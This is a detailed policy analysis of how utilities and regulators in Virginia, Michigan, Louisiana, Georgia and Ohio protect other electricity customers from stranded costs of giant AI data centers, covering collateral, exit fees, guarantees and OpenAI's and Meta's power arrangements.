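An exit fee or a charge for reducing capacity is a debt, so if the customer goes bankrupt, the utility has to claim it alongside other creditors and may recover only a fraction. Financial assurances vary a lot in how well they protect the utility from that loss. The table ranks them roughly from strongest to weakest.

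| Assurance | Who pays if the customer is insolvent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for equipment before construction | The customer already has | Covers only that equipment |
| Cash deposit | The utility keeps the cash | Ties up the customer's money |
| Irrevocable letter of credit | A bank | Can expire without a renewal |
| Surety bond | An insurer | The insurer may dispute the claim |
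| Parent-company guarantee | The parent | Fails if the parent does |
| Exit fee alone | Perhaps nobody | The utility waits with other creditors |

Regulators differ on which forms of financial security they accept. Virginia's commission accepts guarantees from third parties. Michigan's accepts cash and letters of credit by default, and considers a parent company's guarantee only case by case. The Michigan commission worried that an industry-wide decline would also hurt "otherwise healthy corporate parents," which is reasonable when parent and subsidiary are both invested in AI. NRDC also prefers cash and letters of credit, and argues that new ways of financing data centers have made parent guarantees and surety bonds less reliable.

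If data centers pay before construction, less of the cost can be stranded when a project is delayed, reduced or canceled. A later order in Virginia envisions data centers paying part of a project's cost this way, according to E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*.

### How much collateral is enough?

Virginia and Michigan calculate the collateral differently. In Virginia, Dominion's customers must post $1.5 million per megawatt, with a discount of up to 70 percent for good credit, and they get back one-fourteenth of the total each year. In Michigan, Consumers Energy's customers must by default post half of the minimum payments remaining on their contracts, recalculated every year. The table applies both rules to the 1,000 MW campus, assuming a 15-year contract and a minimum payment of $12 million a month from the first month.

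| | At the start | After year 5 | After year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid cost of the two plants | $2.00 billion | $1.67 billion | $1.33 billion |
| Exit fee (remaining minimum payments) | $2.16 billion | $1.44 billion | $720 million |
| Collateral, Dominion's rule | $1.5 billion | $964 million | $429 million |
| Collateral, Dominion's rule with the largest discount | $450 million | $289 million | $129 million |
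| Collateral, Michigan's rule | $1.08 billion | $720 million | $360 million |

If the owner goes bankrupt after year 5, Dominion's full collateral covers about two-thirds of the exit fee, and Michigan's covers half. If the owner received the largest credit discount, Dominion's collateral covers only a fifth. Dominion's actual contracts last 14 years, so its exit fee would be slightly lower then, about $1.3 billion. The discount makes sense for a company that is very unlikely to default, but a company's credit can get much worse over that time.

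The $12 million minimum is also somewhat low. The Data Center Coalition calculated that a 500 MW data center in Michigan would owe at least $119.7 million a year, which would make the monthly minimum for 1,000 MW about $20 million. Michigan's collateral would rise in proportion, to about $1.2 billion after year 5, while Dominion's would stay the same because it depends only on megawatts.

The coalition thinks Michigan's rule requires too much collateral. It told the commission that defaults are rare and that two years of a customer's payments, excluding fuel, would cover the utility until it found a replacement customer. In the example, two years of minimum payments come to $288 million. The commission rejected the two-year amount because the evidence suggested it would barely cover the estimated cost of connecting the customers, before any power plants. The coalition also wanted the collateral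 to grow in step with the utility's spending, since the utility would lose nothing if a customer left before it had ordered anything. That request seems arithmetically reasonable to me.

### Who stands behind Meta's guarantee in Louisiana?

Even a large guarantee is useful only if everyone agrees on who gave it and whether it still applies. In August 2025, Louisiana's commission allowed the utility Entergy to build three gas plants, then expected to cost $3.2 billion, for Meta's Hyperion data center. Entergy's 15-year power contract is with Laidley LLC, which was a Meta subsidiary at the time. The minimum bill is meant to cover the plants' full cost while the contract runs. But S&P Global reported that the termination fee does not cover the project's full cost, because Entergy and the commission's staff could not get Meta to agree to that.

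In October, Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, which took an 80 percent stake in the data center. The venture's holding company, Beignet Investor, now owns Laidley. Meta rents the data center and can end the lease every four years.

In January 2026, two nonprofit groups asked the commission to investigate Meta's new financing arrangement. Their lawyer argued in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller, 2026) that the only signed guarantee came from a company that was no longer Laidley's parent, and that the new parent had no assets apart from the data center. Entergy called the claim of risk to customers "simply false" and said Meta's guarantee remained "in full force" whatever happened to the financing, according to Richland Today's *Groups question Meta’s financing deal* (2026). Entergy executives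 also describe the power contract as irrevocable, according to Business Report's *Regulators say Meta data center ownership shift doesn’t warrant investigation*.

Entergy is probably right that the sale did not shorten the power contract. Meta's four-year exit is in its lease, and Laidley would still owe Entergy the minimum bill after Meta moved out. A guarantee also doesn't normally lapse when the guarantor sells the company it covers, unless the document says so. But Laidley would have little income without a tenant, so Entergy's ability to collect would depend largely on the wording of Meta's guarantee and any cap in it. The groups asked for an uncapped guarantee from Laidley's new parent, and for a legal opinion on whether Entergy's claims would come ahead of the investors'.

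The investors in Meta's data center got better terms than Entergy's other customers. Miller writes that Meta has promised to make up the difference if it leaves and the data center sells for too little to repay the bondholders and Blue Owl.

The groups also wanted the commission to review whether Entergy had acted prudently, which could have moved some costs to its shareholders. They cited a 2019 decision in South Carolina, where regulators barred a utility from recovering $1.962 billion it had spent on an abandoned nuclear project because they found the utility had deliberately withheld information. Louisiana's commission voted 4–1 in February not to open a formal investigation into the ownership change, according to The Hayride's *Meta, Entergy in deal to triple power to Hyperion data center* (2026).

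More money is now at stake. One of the plants is over its original budget (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*), and Entergy wants to build seven more. The commission plans to vote on them on December 16, though opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

OpenAI could face the same question if it sold a campus to investors and rented it back. A guarantee that names OpenAI itself and states that it remains in force after a sale would prevent much of the dispute.

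### Could the utility sell the power to someone else?

Power plants can still serve other customers when one leaves. Entergy says its new plants could serve all its customers after the 15-year contract ends, as it retires older, less efficient ones. Michigan's commission requires Consumers Energy to try to sell a departed customer's capacity or use it for others, and to reduce the exit fee accordingly. Where power is scarce, another data center company might want to take over the whole site.

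How much this is worth depends heavily on the market at the time. Suppose the two plants in the example are in PJM, which counts them as 1,000 MW of reliable capacity. In year 6, the year after the campus leaves, they cost $183 million in depreciation and return. At the July 2026 auction price of $325 per MW-day, they would earn $119 million for their capacity, plus any profit from selling electricity. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, they would earn less than $11 million for their capacity.

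If a data center closed early, it would most likely be during an AI slump, when several utilities would be trying to sell spare capacity as demand for it fell. Louisiana would be badly placed because the ten plants planned for Meta would add more than 30 percent to the state's generating capacity, according to Fortune (2026).

Using the plants to replace old ones would help, but if an old plant could have run for another ten years, customers would be paying for its replacement ten years early.

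### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). It therefore lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, an improvement from about $1.50 in the previous quarter, but the Wall Street Journal says the company "remains far off from profitability" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). In October, OpenAI also put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

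A power contract is small compared with these sums, so OpenAI is unlikely to abandon a working campus just to save on electricity. The example's minimum bill of $144 million a year is about 0.4 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the $1.44 billion exit fee equals about 12 days of its operating losses.

The greater danger is that OpenAI runs short of money to meet all its obligations at once. Under the example's terms, leaving after year 5 would cost it $4.6 billion for a 3,200 MW campus like the one planned in Georgia. It also has other large commitments, including a 20-year lease in Ohio. It expects to pay for that lease partly with money from investors, though it says it will pay only as the capacity is completed.

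Investors have so far kept funding OpenAI's losses, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, which could raise much more. But investors would be least willing to fund it in an AI slump, when a utility would also find it hardest to resell the power. A utility would therefore be unwise to give OpenAI the largest credit discount or to rely on its guarantee alone. Credit support from a richer company, such as Nvidia's in Ohio, is better, but a slump would hurt Nvidia too, so cash or a letter of credit from a large bank is safer.

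The Compact allows any of these, because OpenAI does not specify the form, amount or duration of its assurances. OpenAI could post a letter of credit on Dominion's full terms, or guarantee a subsidiary's debts and let the guarantee expire when the campus opens. If OpenAI collapsed after year 5 of the example contract, the utility would collect $964 million under the letter of credit but nothing under the expired guarantee.

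## What does OpenAI's power contract in Georgia show?

OpenAI has already signed a power contract for its planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, the clearest candidate for coverage by the Compact. State rules require the contract to include a minimum bill, termination terms and collateral. But Georgia Power filed the document with the state commission "as trade secret in its entirety" (Haswell, 2026, *Executed Large Load Contract Filing*). Outsiders therefore have to judge it from those rules, the companies' public promises, and a letter in which Georgia Power accepted further obligations to win the support of the commission's staff.

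OpenAI calls the $20 billion development Project Camellia. Georgia Power will deliver the contracted 3,210 MW in phases between 2028 and 2032. According to *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026), that is about the output of three of the nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle and would make the campus the largest electricity user in the state.

### How the contract took effect

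Georgia Power gave the commission an unsigned contract of about 100 pages on July 15, 2026. A week later, OpenAI announced the campus and promised that residents' rates would not rise because of it. OpenAI added that under the commission's rules, the costs of serving the campus "cannot be passed on to existing ratepayers."

On August 13, the day before the commission staff's deadline, their director of utilities, Tom Bond, told the commissioners that staff would object unless Georgia Power agreed to certain changes. The utility then agreed to treat the contract as if it had filed it on July 27, which moved the deadline to August 26, as The Current GA (2026) reported. On that day, staff and Georgia Power signed a joint letter, published by the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026), in which staff said they did not object. Georgia Power filed the signed contract the next morning.

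The five commissioners never voted on the contract. WSB-TV reported that the commission had approved it, but under the commission's procedure, a contract takes effect without a vote if staff raise no objection within 30 days. If staff object, it still takes effect unless the commissioners act to stop it within another 30 days.

A vote might well have had the same result. The Republican chairman, Jason Shaw, and Alicia Johnson, a Democrat whose district includes Effingham County, both publicly supported the final terms. But a vote would have required a public meeting and made each commissioner answerable for the decision. NRDC and its allies had suggested requiring a vote on any contract above a threshold such as 500 MW or $1 billion of investment. OpenAI's contract is for more than six times that 500 MW threshold.

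### Georgia's rules for customers of 100 MW or more

The Georgia Public Service Commission approved new rules for very large customers in January 2025 and filled in the details that April. Its *Order on Georgia Power Company’s Revision to Rules and Regulations* (2025) requires such a customer to pay the regular rate or a minimum bill each month, whichever is higher. Georgia Power sets the minimum in each contract to recover the cost of the power plants and transmission lines needed to serve that customer.

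The commission can raise the regular rate later, and the campus then has to pay the new rate. But the minimum stays fixed for the life of the contract, even if the power plants cost more than Georgia Power expected.

This is a good design. It comes close to charging the higher of average and incremental cost, so if Georgia Power sets the minimum correctly, other customers can gain from the campus but can't lose. But outsiders can't check the minimum. In April 2025, even staff had seen only a framework for calculating it, not "a definitive calculation that Staff can replicate."

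The minimum also leaves out at least one cost. Commission staff confirmed at a December 2025 hearing that the new contracts do not account for the risk that large customers raise fuel costs, according to Sherrier (2025), *Post-Hearing Brief of Georgia Interfaith Power & Light and Southface Energy Institute*. Sherrier, a lawyer for groups opposing Georgia Power's expansion, argued that this fell short of the commission's instruction to protect existing customers from "any of the costs" of adding large ones. Georgia Power described that instruction as covering "incremental costs." If the campus raised fuel costs, the increase would also break OpenAI's promise about rates, which made no exception for fuel.

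### Leaving early

Under the April order, a customer that ends its contract early owes the minimum bill for every remaining month. The contracts Georgia Power signed appear to be much weaker. Sherrier quotes hearing testimony that a customer can leave by giving two years' notice and then paying the minimum bill for about two more years. In June 2026, Commissioner Peter Hubbard, a Democrat, likewise said that loopholes in the rules let a company make only four years of payments instead of the full 15, according to The Current GA's *State regulator reviews OpenAI Georgia Power contract* (2026).

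The next table shows how much difference this makes for a 1,000 MW campus with a minimum bill of $12 million a month, if its owner gives notice at the end of year 5.

| | 15-year contract | 25-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum bills left on the contract | $1.44 billion | $2.88 billion |
| Minimum bills the owner has to pay | $576 million | $576 million |
| Minimum bills never paid | $864 million | $2.30 billion |

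For a campus the size of OpenAI's, the unpaid amounts would be about $2.8 billion and $7.4 billion.

The terms of OpenAI's contract are secret, so it may have a stricter exit clause. But Hubbard told supporters in August that OpenAI could leave the contract early and that the money for the remaining years would not be there. The joint letter also refers to a "termination provision" in the large-customer contracts generally.

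In its July announcement, Georgia Power (2026) mentioned a "25-year agreement" with OpenAI, which is longer than the 20 years that NRDC recommends. But the phrase appears in a sentence about cutting the campus's power when demand is high, so the minimum bill may not last as long. If OpenAI can leave after four years of payments, a 25-year contract protects other customers little more than a 15-year one. Sherrier gives a 45-year lifetime for the gas plants that Georgia Power wants to build. If a new plant takes that long to pay off, 44 percent of its cost would still be unpaid after 25 years, even if the campus stayed for the whole contract.

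### The environmental groups' objection

In August 2026, NRDC, the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy asked staff to object to the contract. Most of their letter describes protections they wanted the contract to include, such as a minimum length, exit fees and collateral. They also complained about the secrecy of the contract, whose public version was completely redacted, and wanted a public process in which others could examine who would bear the risk.

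Utilities sometimes have good reasons to keep contracts secret. Georgia Power argues that publishing its contracts could put it at an economic disadvantage, and Haswell's filing adds that a nondisclosure agreement covers this one. In such cases, commissions commonly let other parties' lawyers and experts read a contract if they promise to keep it confidential. But Sherrier writes that Georgia Power refused to show the new contracts even to parties that had signed a confidentiality agreement, which he calls a major change from its earlier practice. It is hard to see how showing the contracts to those parties would have harmed Georgia Power's competitive position.

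The groups also objected that the rules give Georgia Power too much discretion. Their expert witness, John Wilson, had testified that the rules could give customers meaningful protection "if diligently implemented by Georgia Power." The utility chooses the length of the contract, calculates the minimum bill and sets the collateral. It also earns a profit on the plants it builds for the customer, so it has a reason to offer terms the customer will accept. Staff review is the main check on these decisions. Other parties will have to wait for the cost study in the 2028 rate case, when OpenAI's contract will have been in force for about two years.

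The remaining objection is to how Georgia divides the cost of power plants among customer classes, which is based on each class's demand in the peak hour of each month. NRDC warned that households could end up paying roughly half the cost of plants built for OpenAI, plus a share of the cost of any new gas pipeline.

The arithmetic broadly supports the warning. Sherrier describes Georgia Power's system as about 20,000 MW. If households account for half of that, adding OpenAI's 3,210 MW would reduce their share to 43 percent and give OpenAI 14 percent. Out of every $100 million spent on new plants, households would pay $43 million and OpenAI $14 million. But households' share of the cost of existing plants would also fall from 50 to 43 percent, which NRDC's letter doesn't mention. For every $100 a year that a kilowatt of new capacity costs above a kilowatt of old, other customers would pay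 about $277 million more a year under the earlier formula for average pricing, with households paying half of that.

The minimum bill is supposed to prevent this. If it recovers the whole incremental cost, OpenAI pays more than its allocated share and the commission can credit the difference to other customers. In April 2024 the commission also told Georgia Power to file cost allocation studies that would ensure data centers pay their total costs, according to a Georgia Public Service Commission summary. The groups' objection is therefore strongest if the minimum bill is too low, but only Georgia Power, its customer and the regulators can see the amount.

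Georgia Power replied that it was "confident the contract includes strong financial safeguards." Fitz Johnson, a Republican who served on the commission when it approved the rules, called them among the strongest in the country but said the commission had to enforce them.

### What Georgia Power conceded

The joint letter of August 26 answers part of the objection. Georgia Power agreed that if a data center leaves early, it will not ask customers below 100 MW to cover the resulting shortfall in future rate cases. This applies to every data center with a contract under the new rules. In plain words, the letter defines the shortfall as:

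**shortfall = forecast cost of serving these data centers − what they pay over their original contract terms − termination payments − savings and other benefits**

The savings include money from selling the unused capacity to someone else and the cost of other plants that Georgia Power no longer has to build.

Suppose Georgia Power expects to spend $30 billion serving all these data centers over their contracts. One leaves, and their total payments fall to $27 billion, plus $1 billion in termination payments. Georgia Power sells some of the unused power for $500 million. That leaves a shortfall of $1.5 billion, which the utility can't ask households to pay.

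The August promise is a real improvement on a contract that a customer can leave after four years of payments. Under Georgia law, once the commission has certified a power plant, it can exclude the construction costs from rates only for reasons such as fraud, concealment or imprudence. Hubbard had told supporters that if OpenAI left, a Republican commission would make ratepayers pay for the infrastructure and a Democratic one would make shareholders pay. The law makes it much harder to charge shareholders than he suggested. With the August promise, the commission would not need to prove that Georgia Power had done anything wrong.

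But the protection has gaps. It uses the forecast cost, so if the plants in the example cost $3 billion more than expected, the shortfall would still be counted as $1.5 billion and the promise would not cover the overrun. It ends with the original contracts, when the plants will still have decades to run. It also excludes data centers that signed before the new rules, which were most of them as of November 2025, according to AJC's *Analysts warn Georgia Power bills will rise* (2025).

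Because the calculation combines all the data centers, if another company pays $1.5 billion more than it costs to serve, its surplus cancels the shortfall from OpenAI's departure. Households don't receive a bill for the departure, but they lose a surplus that could have lowered their rates. The shortfall also shrinks if Georgia Power closes an old plant and uses OpenAI's plants to supply households instead, but households then start paying for the newer plants.

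If a shortfall remains, the commission decides "if, and how" Georgia Power recovers it, which could include charging other large customers. The letter adds no obligations for OpenAI. The extra protection comes from Georgia Power's shareholders and possibly other data centers and factories, even though OpenAI promised to pay the full cost itself.

Reactions to the letter were mixed. Georgia Conservation Voters, an advocacy group, said the deal "might represent the cutting edge of data center regulation," but only if the commission enforced it, according to The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power’s massive contract with OpenAI* (2026). Liz Coyle of the consumer group Georgia Watch complained that it was "full of 'ifs.'" Maggie Shober, research director at the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, said it still did not explain how Georgia Power calculates the cost of serving a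 data center, according to Winckler's *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*.

Georgia Power also agreed to publish a summary of each new contract and a twice-yearly report on its data center customers. The summary of OpenAI's contract was due within ten days. AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026) said it was unclear how detailed the summaries would be.

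### Will household bills fall?

Georgia Power has given two estimates of the benefit to a typical household, $8.50 a month ($102 a year) and $15 a month ($180 a year). Both are for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and cover only 2029 through 2031.

| Promised saving | Date of promise | Yearly revenue from large customers behind it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.50 a month | December 2025 | $556 million | None; Georgia Power guarantees it |
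| $15 a month | August 2026 | About $950 million | Enough approved contracts to use the new power plants |

The revenue behind the first figure is reported in the Washington Examiner's *Georgia Power puts new agreement on the table for data center loads* (2025). For the second, tED magazine reports that Georgia Power counts both the projects announced so far and projected future growth. Georgia Power had already promised $8.50 of the $15 monthly saving without OpenAI, and the other $6.50 depends partly on customers who have not signed yet. *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the utility's claim as a $15 saving from OpenAI.

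The promise works through the revenue forecast in the 2028 rate case. The commission estimates how much large customers will pay, then sets everyone else's rates to cover the rest. Georgia Power has agreed to a minimum for that estimate. If the forecast is $950 million and the data centers pay only $600 million, the utility must absorb the other $350 million until the commission sets new rates. This gives households useful protection against an AI slump in those three years.

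But a revenue minimum doesn't limit costs. In December 2025, the commission voted 5–0 to let Georgia Power add 9,885 MW of capacity, at a construction cost of $16.3 billion. About 80 percent of the capacity is for data centers, so their share of the cost is about $13 billion. With the earlier example's 7 percent return and 30 years of depreciation, that adds about $1.35 billion to the revenue requirement in the first full year, before fuel and taxes.

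The $950 million could therefore be either what remains after the data centers have paid for their plants or everything they pay toward the system. In the first case, other customers save that much. In the second, the money falls $400 million short of the cost of the plants, and other customers are worse off than if the data centers had never come. Georgia Power calls the money "incremental revenue," which suggests the second meaning, but also describes it as savings for customers, which makes sense only with the first. Sherrier reports that the company's witnesses could not say at the December hearing whether the analysis behind the $8.50 figure included the costs of the existing system. Georgia Power should have to publish that calculation long before the 2028 rate case.

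The savings also cover only a small part of the period in which customers carry the risk. Georgia Power puts them at $2.847 billion over the three years, about 5 percent of the $50 billion to $60 billion that staff expect customers to pay for the new plants. Staff's estimate covers only the 7,065 MW that Georgia Power will build itself. If data centers stay and pay their share, most of this money will come from them, so the comparison exaggerates the danger to households. Much still depends on what happens after 2031, when the promise ends.

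### The plants came before the contracts

Commission staff initially opposed approving all 9,885 MW because Georgia Power had not signed enough customers to use it. They testified in November 2025 that the new billing rules and the utility's assurances did not protect existing customers well enough. Sherrier reports that even after agreeing to a settlement, staff considered about half of the projected need speculative. Georgia Power had just removed 14,345 MW of proposed projects from its list of possible customers.

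In the settlement, staff accepted all the new capacity, and Georgia Power agreed to the $8.50 saving and to back the expected revenue through 2031. Shaw said in the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025) that data centers "or, if necessary, Georgia Power itself" would pay for the new plants. The commission also said it would have "ample time" to change or reverse its approval if the customers didn't come. That is hard to reconcile with its staff's testimony that the commission's power to disallow costs would be "severely constrained" after certification.

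OpenAI's contract makes the expansion less speculative, because 3,210 MW is almost a third of the approved capacity. But it also concentrates the risk in a single company with large losses. If thirty smaller data centers had signed for the same amount, Georgia Power could have coped with one or two of them failing. If OpenAI left, closing or selling any one plant would not make up for the lost demand.

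### Cutting 1,000 MW when the grid is short

OpenAI agreed to give up as much as 1,000 MW when the grid is short of power, which is a form of demand response. Georgia Power decides when to make the cuts. Its announcement refers only to "certain times" and doesn't specify a maximum number of hours, a notice period or a price.

Such cuts mainly avoid the cost of building power plants, some of which hardly run outside the busiest hours of the year. If OpenAI reliably uses 1,000 MW less in those hours, Georgia Power needs at least 1,000 MW less capacity. Judging by the construction cost of the December expansion, that capacity would cost about $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion to build, depending on whether the $16.3 billion covers all of the 9,885 MW or only the plants that Georgia Power builds itself. On the earlier 30-year terms, building it would add about $170 million to $240 million to the first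 year's revenue requirement. The cuts save little fuel because they last for so few hours. They also don't avoid the cost of power lines to the campus, which still have to carry the full 3,210 MW at other times.

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that existing US power systems could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up an average of 0.25 percent of the electricity they could use in a year. For a 3,210 MW campus, that equals cutting 1,000 MW for about 70 hours a year. The estimate is optimistic for OpenAI's campus in two ways. The researchers did not model the limits of transmission lines, and they let the new customers cut as much as the grid needed in the worst hours. OpenAI has agreed to give up less than a third of its power, so Georgia Power still needs plants for the other 2,210 MW.

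AI data centers can make such cuts, at least on a small scale. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent work. OpenAI would have to make a slightly deeper cut on a campus thousands of times larger. A three-hour limit would be much less useful in a winter cold spell, when demand can stay high through the night and the following morning. The number of hours for which Georgia Power can call for cuts therefore matters as much as the 1,000 MW.

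So far, the cuts have not replaced any of the approved plants. When Georgia Power asked for the 9,885 MW in 2025, it assumed large customers would provide no flexibility until 2045. The December settlement only required the utility to discuss the options with them and report back, according to Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power’s Major Generation Expansion*. Georgia Power now says OpenAI's flexibility will let it build less "to serve future growth." Households will benefit if the utility subtracts the 1,000 MW from its next request for new plants and OpenAI doesn't get the full value back as a discount.

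### Since the contract took effect

In September, residents and environmental advocates sued over the county's handling of the project, citing public input, environmental effects and electricity costs (Krugman, *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center*, 2026). In October, plaintiffs asked a judge to void the land deal without a trial, alleging that the county's development authority had broken open-meetings and public-records laws (Effingham Herald, *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal*, 2026). If the judge agrees and OpenAI gives up the site, Georgia Power could lose its largest customer before delivering any power, which would test the exit terms much earlier than planned.

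On November 17, Effingham County commissioners approved a preliminary site plan for OpenAI's data center and postponed until January a decision on a moratorium on future data centers, according to Van Brimmer (2026), in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*. The vote on the site plan was unanimous, but OpenAI needs more approvals before it can start construction, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026).

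US Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, visited the site and called for a statewide moratorium on data center construction, which state and local officials would have to adopt because a US senator can't impose one. *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*, from his office, lists several conditions that a project would have to meet before it could go ahead, including no increase in electric bills because of the data center and no nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI has already promised not to raise electric bills, but nobody outside can check that promise without seeing the power contract, which is under a nondisclosure agreement.

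The change that most directly affects OpenAI's bill is at the state commission. In the November elections, Hubbard kept his seat and another Democrat, Sheila Edwards, won an open one. Democrats will hold three of the five seats from January 2027, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026). The Democrats have promised to lower residents' bills.

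The commission's new majority can't easily rewrite a signed contract, and OpenAI's minimum bill is fixed. But the commission can raise the regular rate, which OpenAI must pay whenever it is higher than the minimum, and change how Georgia divides the cost of power plants. It could also require a vote on future contracts. The commission's staff and Georgia Power must discuss the review process after the first twelve contracts, and OpenAI's was the seventh.

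If OpenAI found a higher regular rate too expensive, though, it could leave and owe only the fixed minimum for whatever period its contract requires. The commissioners, unlike the public, can find out how long that period is before they set the new rates. Georgia Power has to file its rate case on July 1, 2028, the year the campus is due to receive its first power.

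## Who pays at data centers that OpenAI rents?

OpenAI itself signed the power contract for Effingham County, Georgia, which is unusual among its big sites. At most of the others, another company owns the campus, and OpenAI either rents it or buys computing from a company that rents it. The Compact covers only campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates, so it excludes rented ones. Other electricity customers may still be well protected there, but by contracts and promises that OpenAI did not necessarily make.

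### Owner, tenant and utility customer

A utility bills the company that signed the electric service agreement and asks that company for collateral. It normally has no claim on a tenant that has not signed anything with it. Data center leases handle this in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who owes the utility and posts collateral | What OpenAI pays |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord buys the power | The landlord | Rent, plus the cost of the power |
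| OpenAI buys the power for a building it rents | OpenAI | Rent to the landlord and the power bill to the utility |
| A company related to the landlord buys or generates the power and resells it | The related company | Rent, plus a price for power under a separate contract |
| A cloud company rents the building and runs the servers | The landlord or the cloud company | A price for computing, with the power included |

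If OpenAI buys the power for a building it rents, it is the utility's customer, as it is in Georgia. The Compact still does not apply because OpenAI does not own the building, which is an odd condition for a promise about electricity.

Suppose OpenAI rents the 1,000 MW campus from the earlier examples, and the landlord buys the power. If OpenAI stops paying rent, the landlord still owes the utility the minimum bill of $12 million a month. A large landlord with many tenants could keep paying while it looked for a replacement. But if the landlord is a company set up to own only this campus, OpenAI's rent is its whole income, and it would soon default too. Laidley, the company that buys power for Meta's data center in Louisiana, is in a similar position.

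Renting can be safer for the utility's other customers than owning, because if the landlord is rich, both OpenAI and the landlord have to fail before the utility goes unpaid. A landlord whose only income is OpenAI's rent adds almost no protection.

### The Ohio campus

OpenAI's largest rented site is the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The campus will have about 8 GW of computing capacity, which counts only power for the servers, not for cooling them. Pike County (2026) expects up to 17 buildings.

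OpenAI also owns shares in SB Energy, its landlord here. OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in the company some months before the lease, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026). These shares do not make OpenAI the owner of the campus in the Compact's sense, but they give it another way to influence how SB Energy treats ratepayers.

The first 800 MW should become available in 2028, "largely using existing AEP infrastructure," OpenAI wrote in August. This could help AEP Ohio's other customers, because the campus would share the cost of lines they already pay for. It would also use up spare capacity that another customer might have needed.

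OpenAI will start paying rent only as SB Energy completes each part of the campus, so SB Energy bears the cost of any delay. If AEP Ohio's data center tariff applies to the first 800 MW, the minimum bill in the first year would be based on 85 percent of 400 MW. At $15 per kilowatt a month, the charge used in the earlier example, SB Energy or a related company would owe about $61 million for that year even if no building was ready and OpenAI was paying nothing.

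The contracts suggest that a company on SB Energy's side will deal with the utility. A filing by the chipmaker Nvidia links the lease to agreements for buying power and for transmission. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*, a "Power Affiliate" will make a commitment to a grid company to ensure that the necessary network upgrades are completed. This looks like the third arrangement in the table, with a related company supplying the power and OpenAI's side paying for it. Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia has announced who will post collateral with AEP Ohio, or how much.

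The tenant is an affiliate of OpenAI, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*. A parent company does not automatically owe its affiliate's debts, so SB Energy's ability to collect the tenant's debts from OpenAI depends on what OpenAI has guaranteed.

### Who pays for Ohio's lines and power plants?

The Ohio promise is clearer than the Compact about who pays for transmission. OpenAI wrote that SB Energy will pay for all the upgrades and new lines the data center needs, at no cost to other ratepayers. This promise covers shared lines as well as the campus's own connection.

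Nvidia (2026) describes the spending as an investment of at least $4.2 billion in "new regional grid infrastructure" with AEP Ohio. Investors usually expect to earn their money back. If SB Energy pays for the lines and AEP Ohio adds nothing to its rate base, other customers are protected even if OpenAI leaves. But those customers will pay if either company can recover the $4.2 billion through regional transmission charges. That would break OpenAI's promise, so the agreement with AEP Ohio needs to prohibit it.

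The promise is less specific about who pays for power plants. OpenAI says the project will pay "its own energy and infrastructure costs," but it names SB Energy as the payer only for lines and upgrades. According to Nvidia's announcement, SB Energy and SoftBank are to build at least 10 GW of new generation. Most of it will presumably come from a $33 billion, 9.2 GW gas plant planned for the same area, which Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease OH Data Center* (2026) calls the largest in US history.

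The company that builds a power plant can pass the cost on to others. SB Energy would recover the $33 billion by selling electricity, presumably most of it to OpenAI. If it spread the cost evenly over 30 years, $11 billion would still be unpaid when the 20-year lease ended. In Georgia, a similar balance would sit in Georgia Power's rate base, and households could end up paying it. Ohio's utilities don't build power plants for their customers, so the loss there should fall on SB Energy and its lenders. This is the best feature of the Ohio arrangement for ratepayers, and it comes more from Ohio's market rules and the choice of a private builder than from OpenAI's promises.

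### The price effect in the region

Pike County is in the PJM grid region, where a new data center campus can raise the price of capacity for customers in 13 states. New power plants can cancel that effect if they are large enough and come online in time.

The first 800 MW of demand may arrive before new power plants are built to supply it. OpenAI wrote that "further development" will require new plants, which implies that the first phase will not. The first phase would then add demand to the PJM region, which in the July auction bought 6,831 MW less capacity than it needed for 2028/29. The 800 MW equals more than a tenth of that shortfall. PJM may already have included the first phase in the demand forecast used for the auction, in which case customers are paying for it before the servers run.

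10 GW of plants may also be slightly too little once the campus is complete. If cooling and other equipment add 10 percent to the servers' 8 GW, the campus would need 8.8 GW at its peak. To cover that, SB Energy would need about 10.7 GW of new plants if PJM credits them at the same rate as its standard reference plant. The phrase "at least 10 GW" allows SB Energy to build that much but does not require it.

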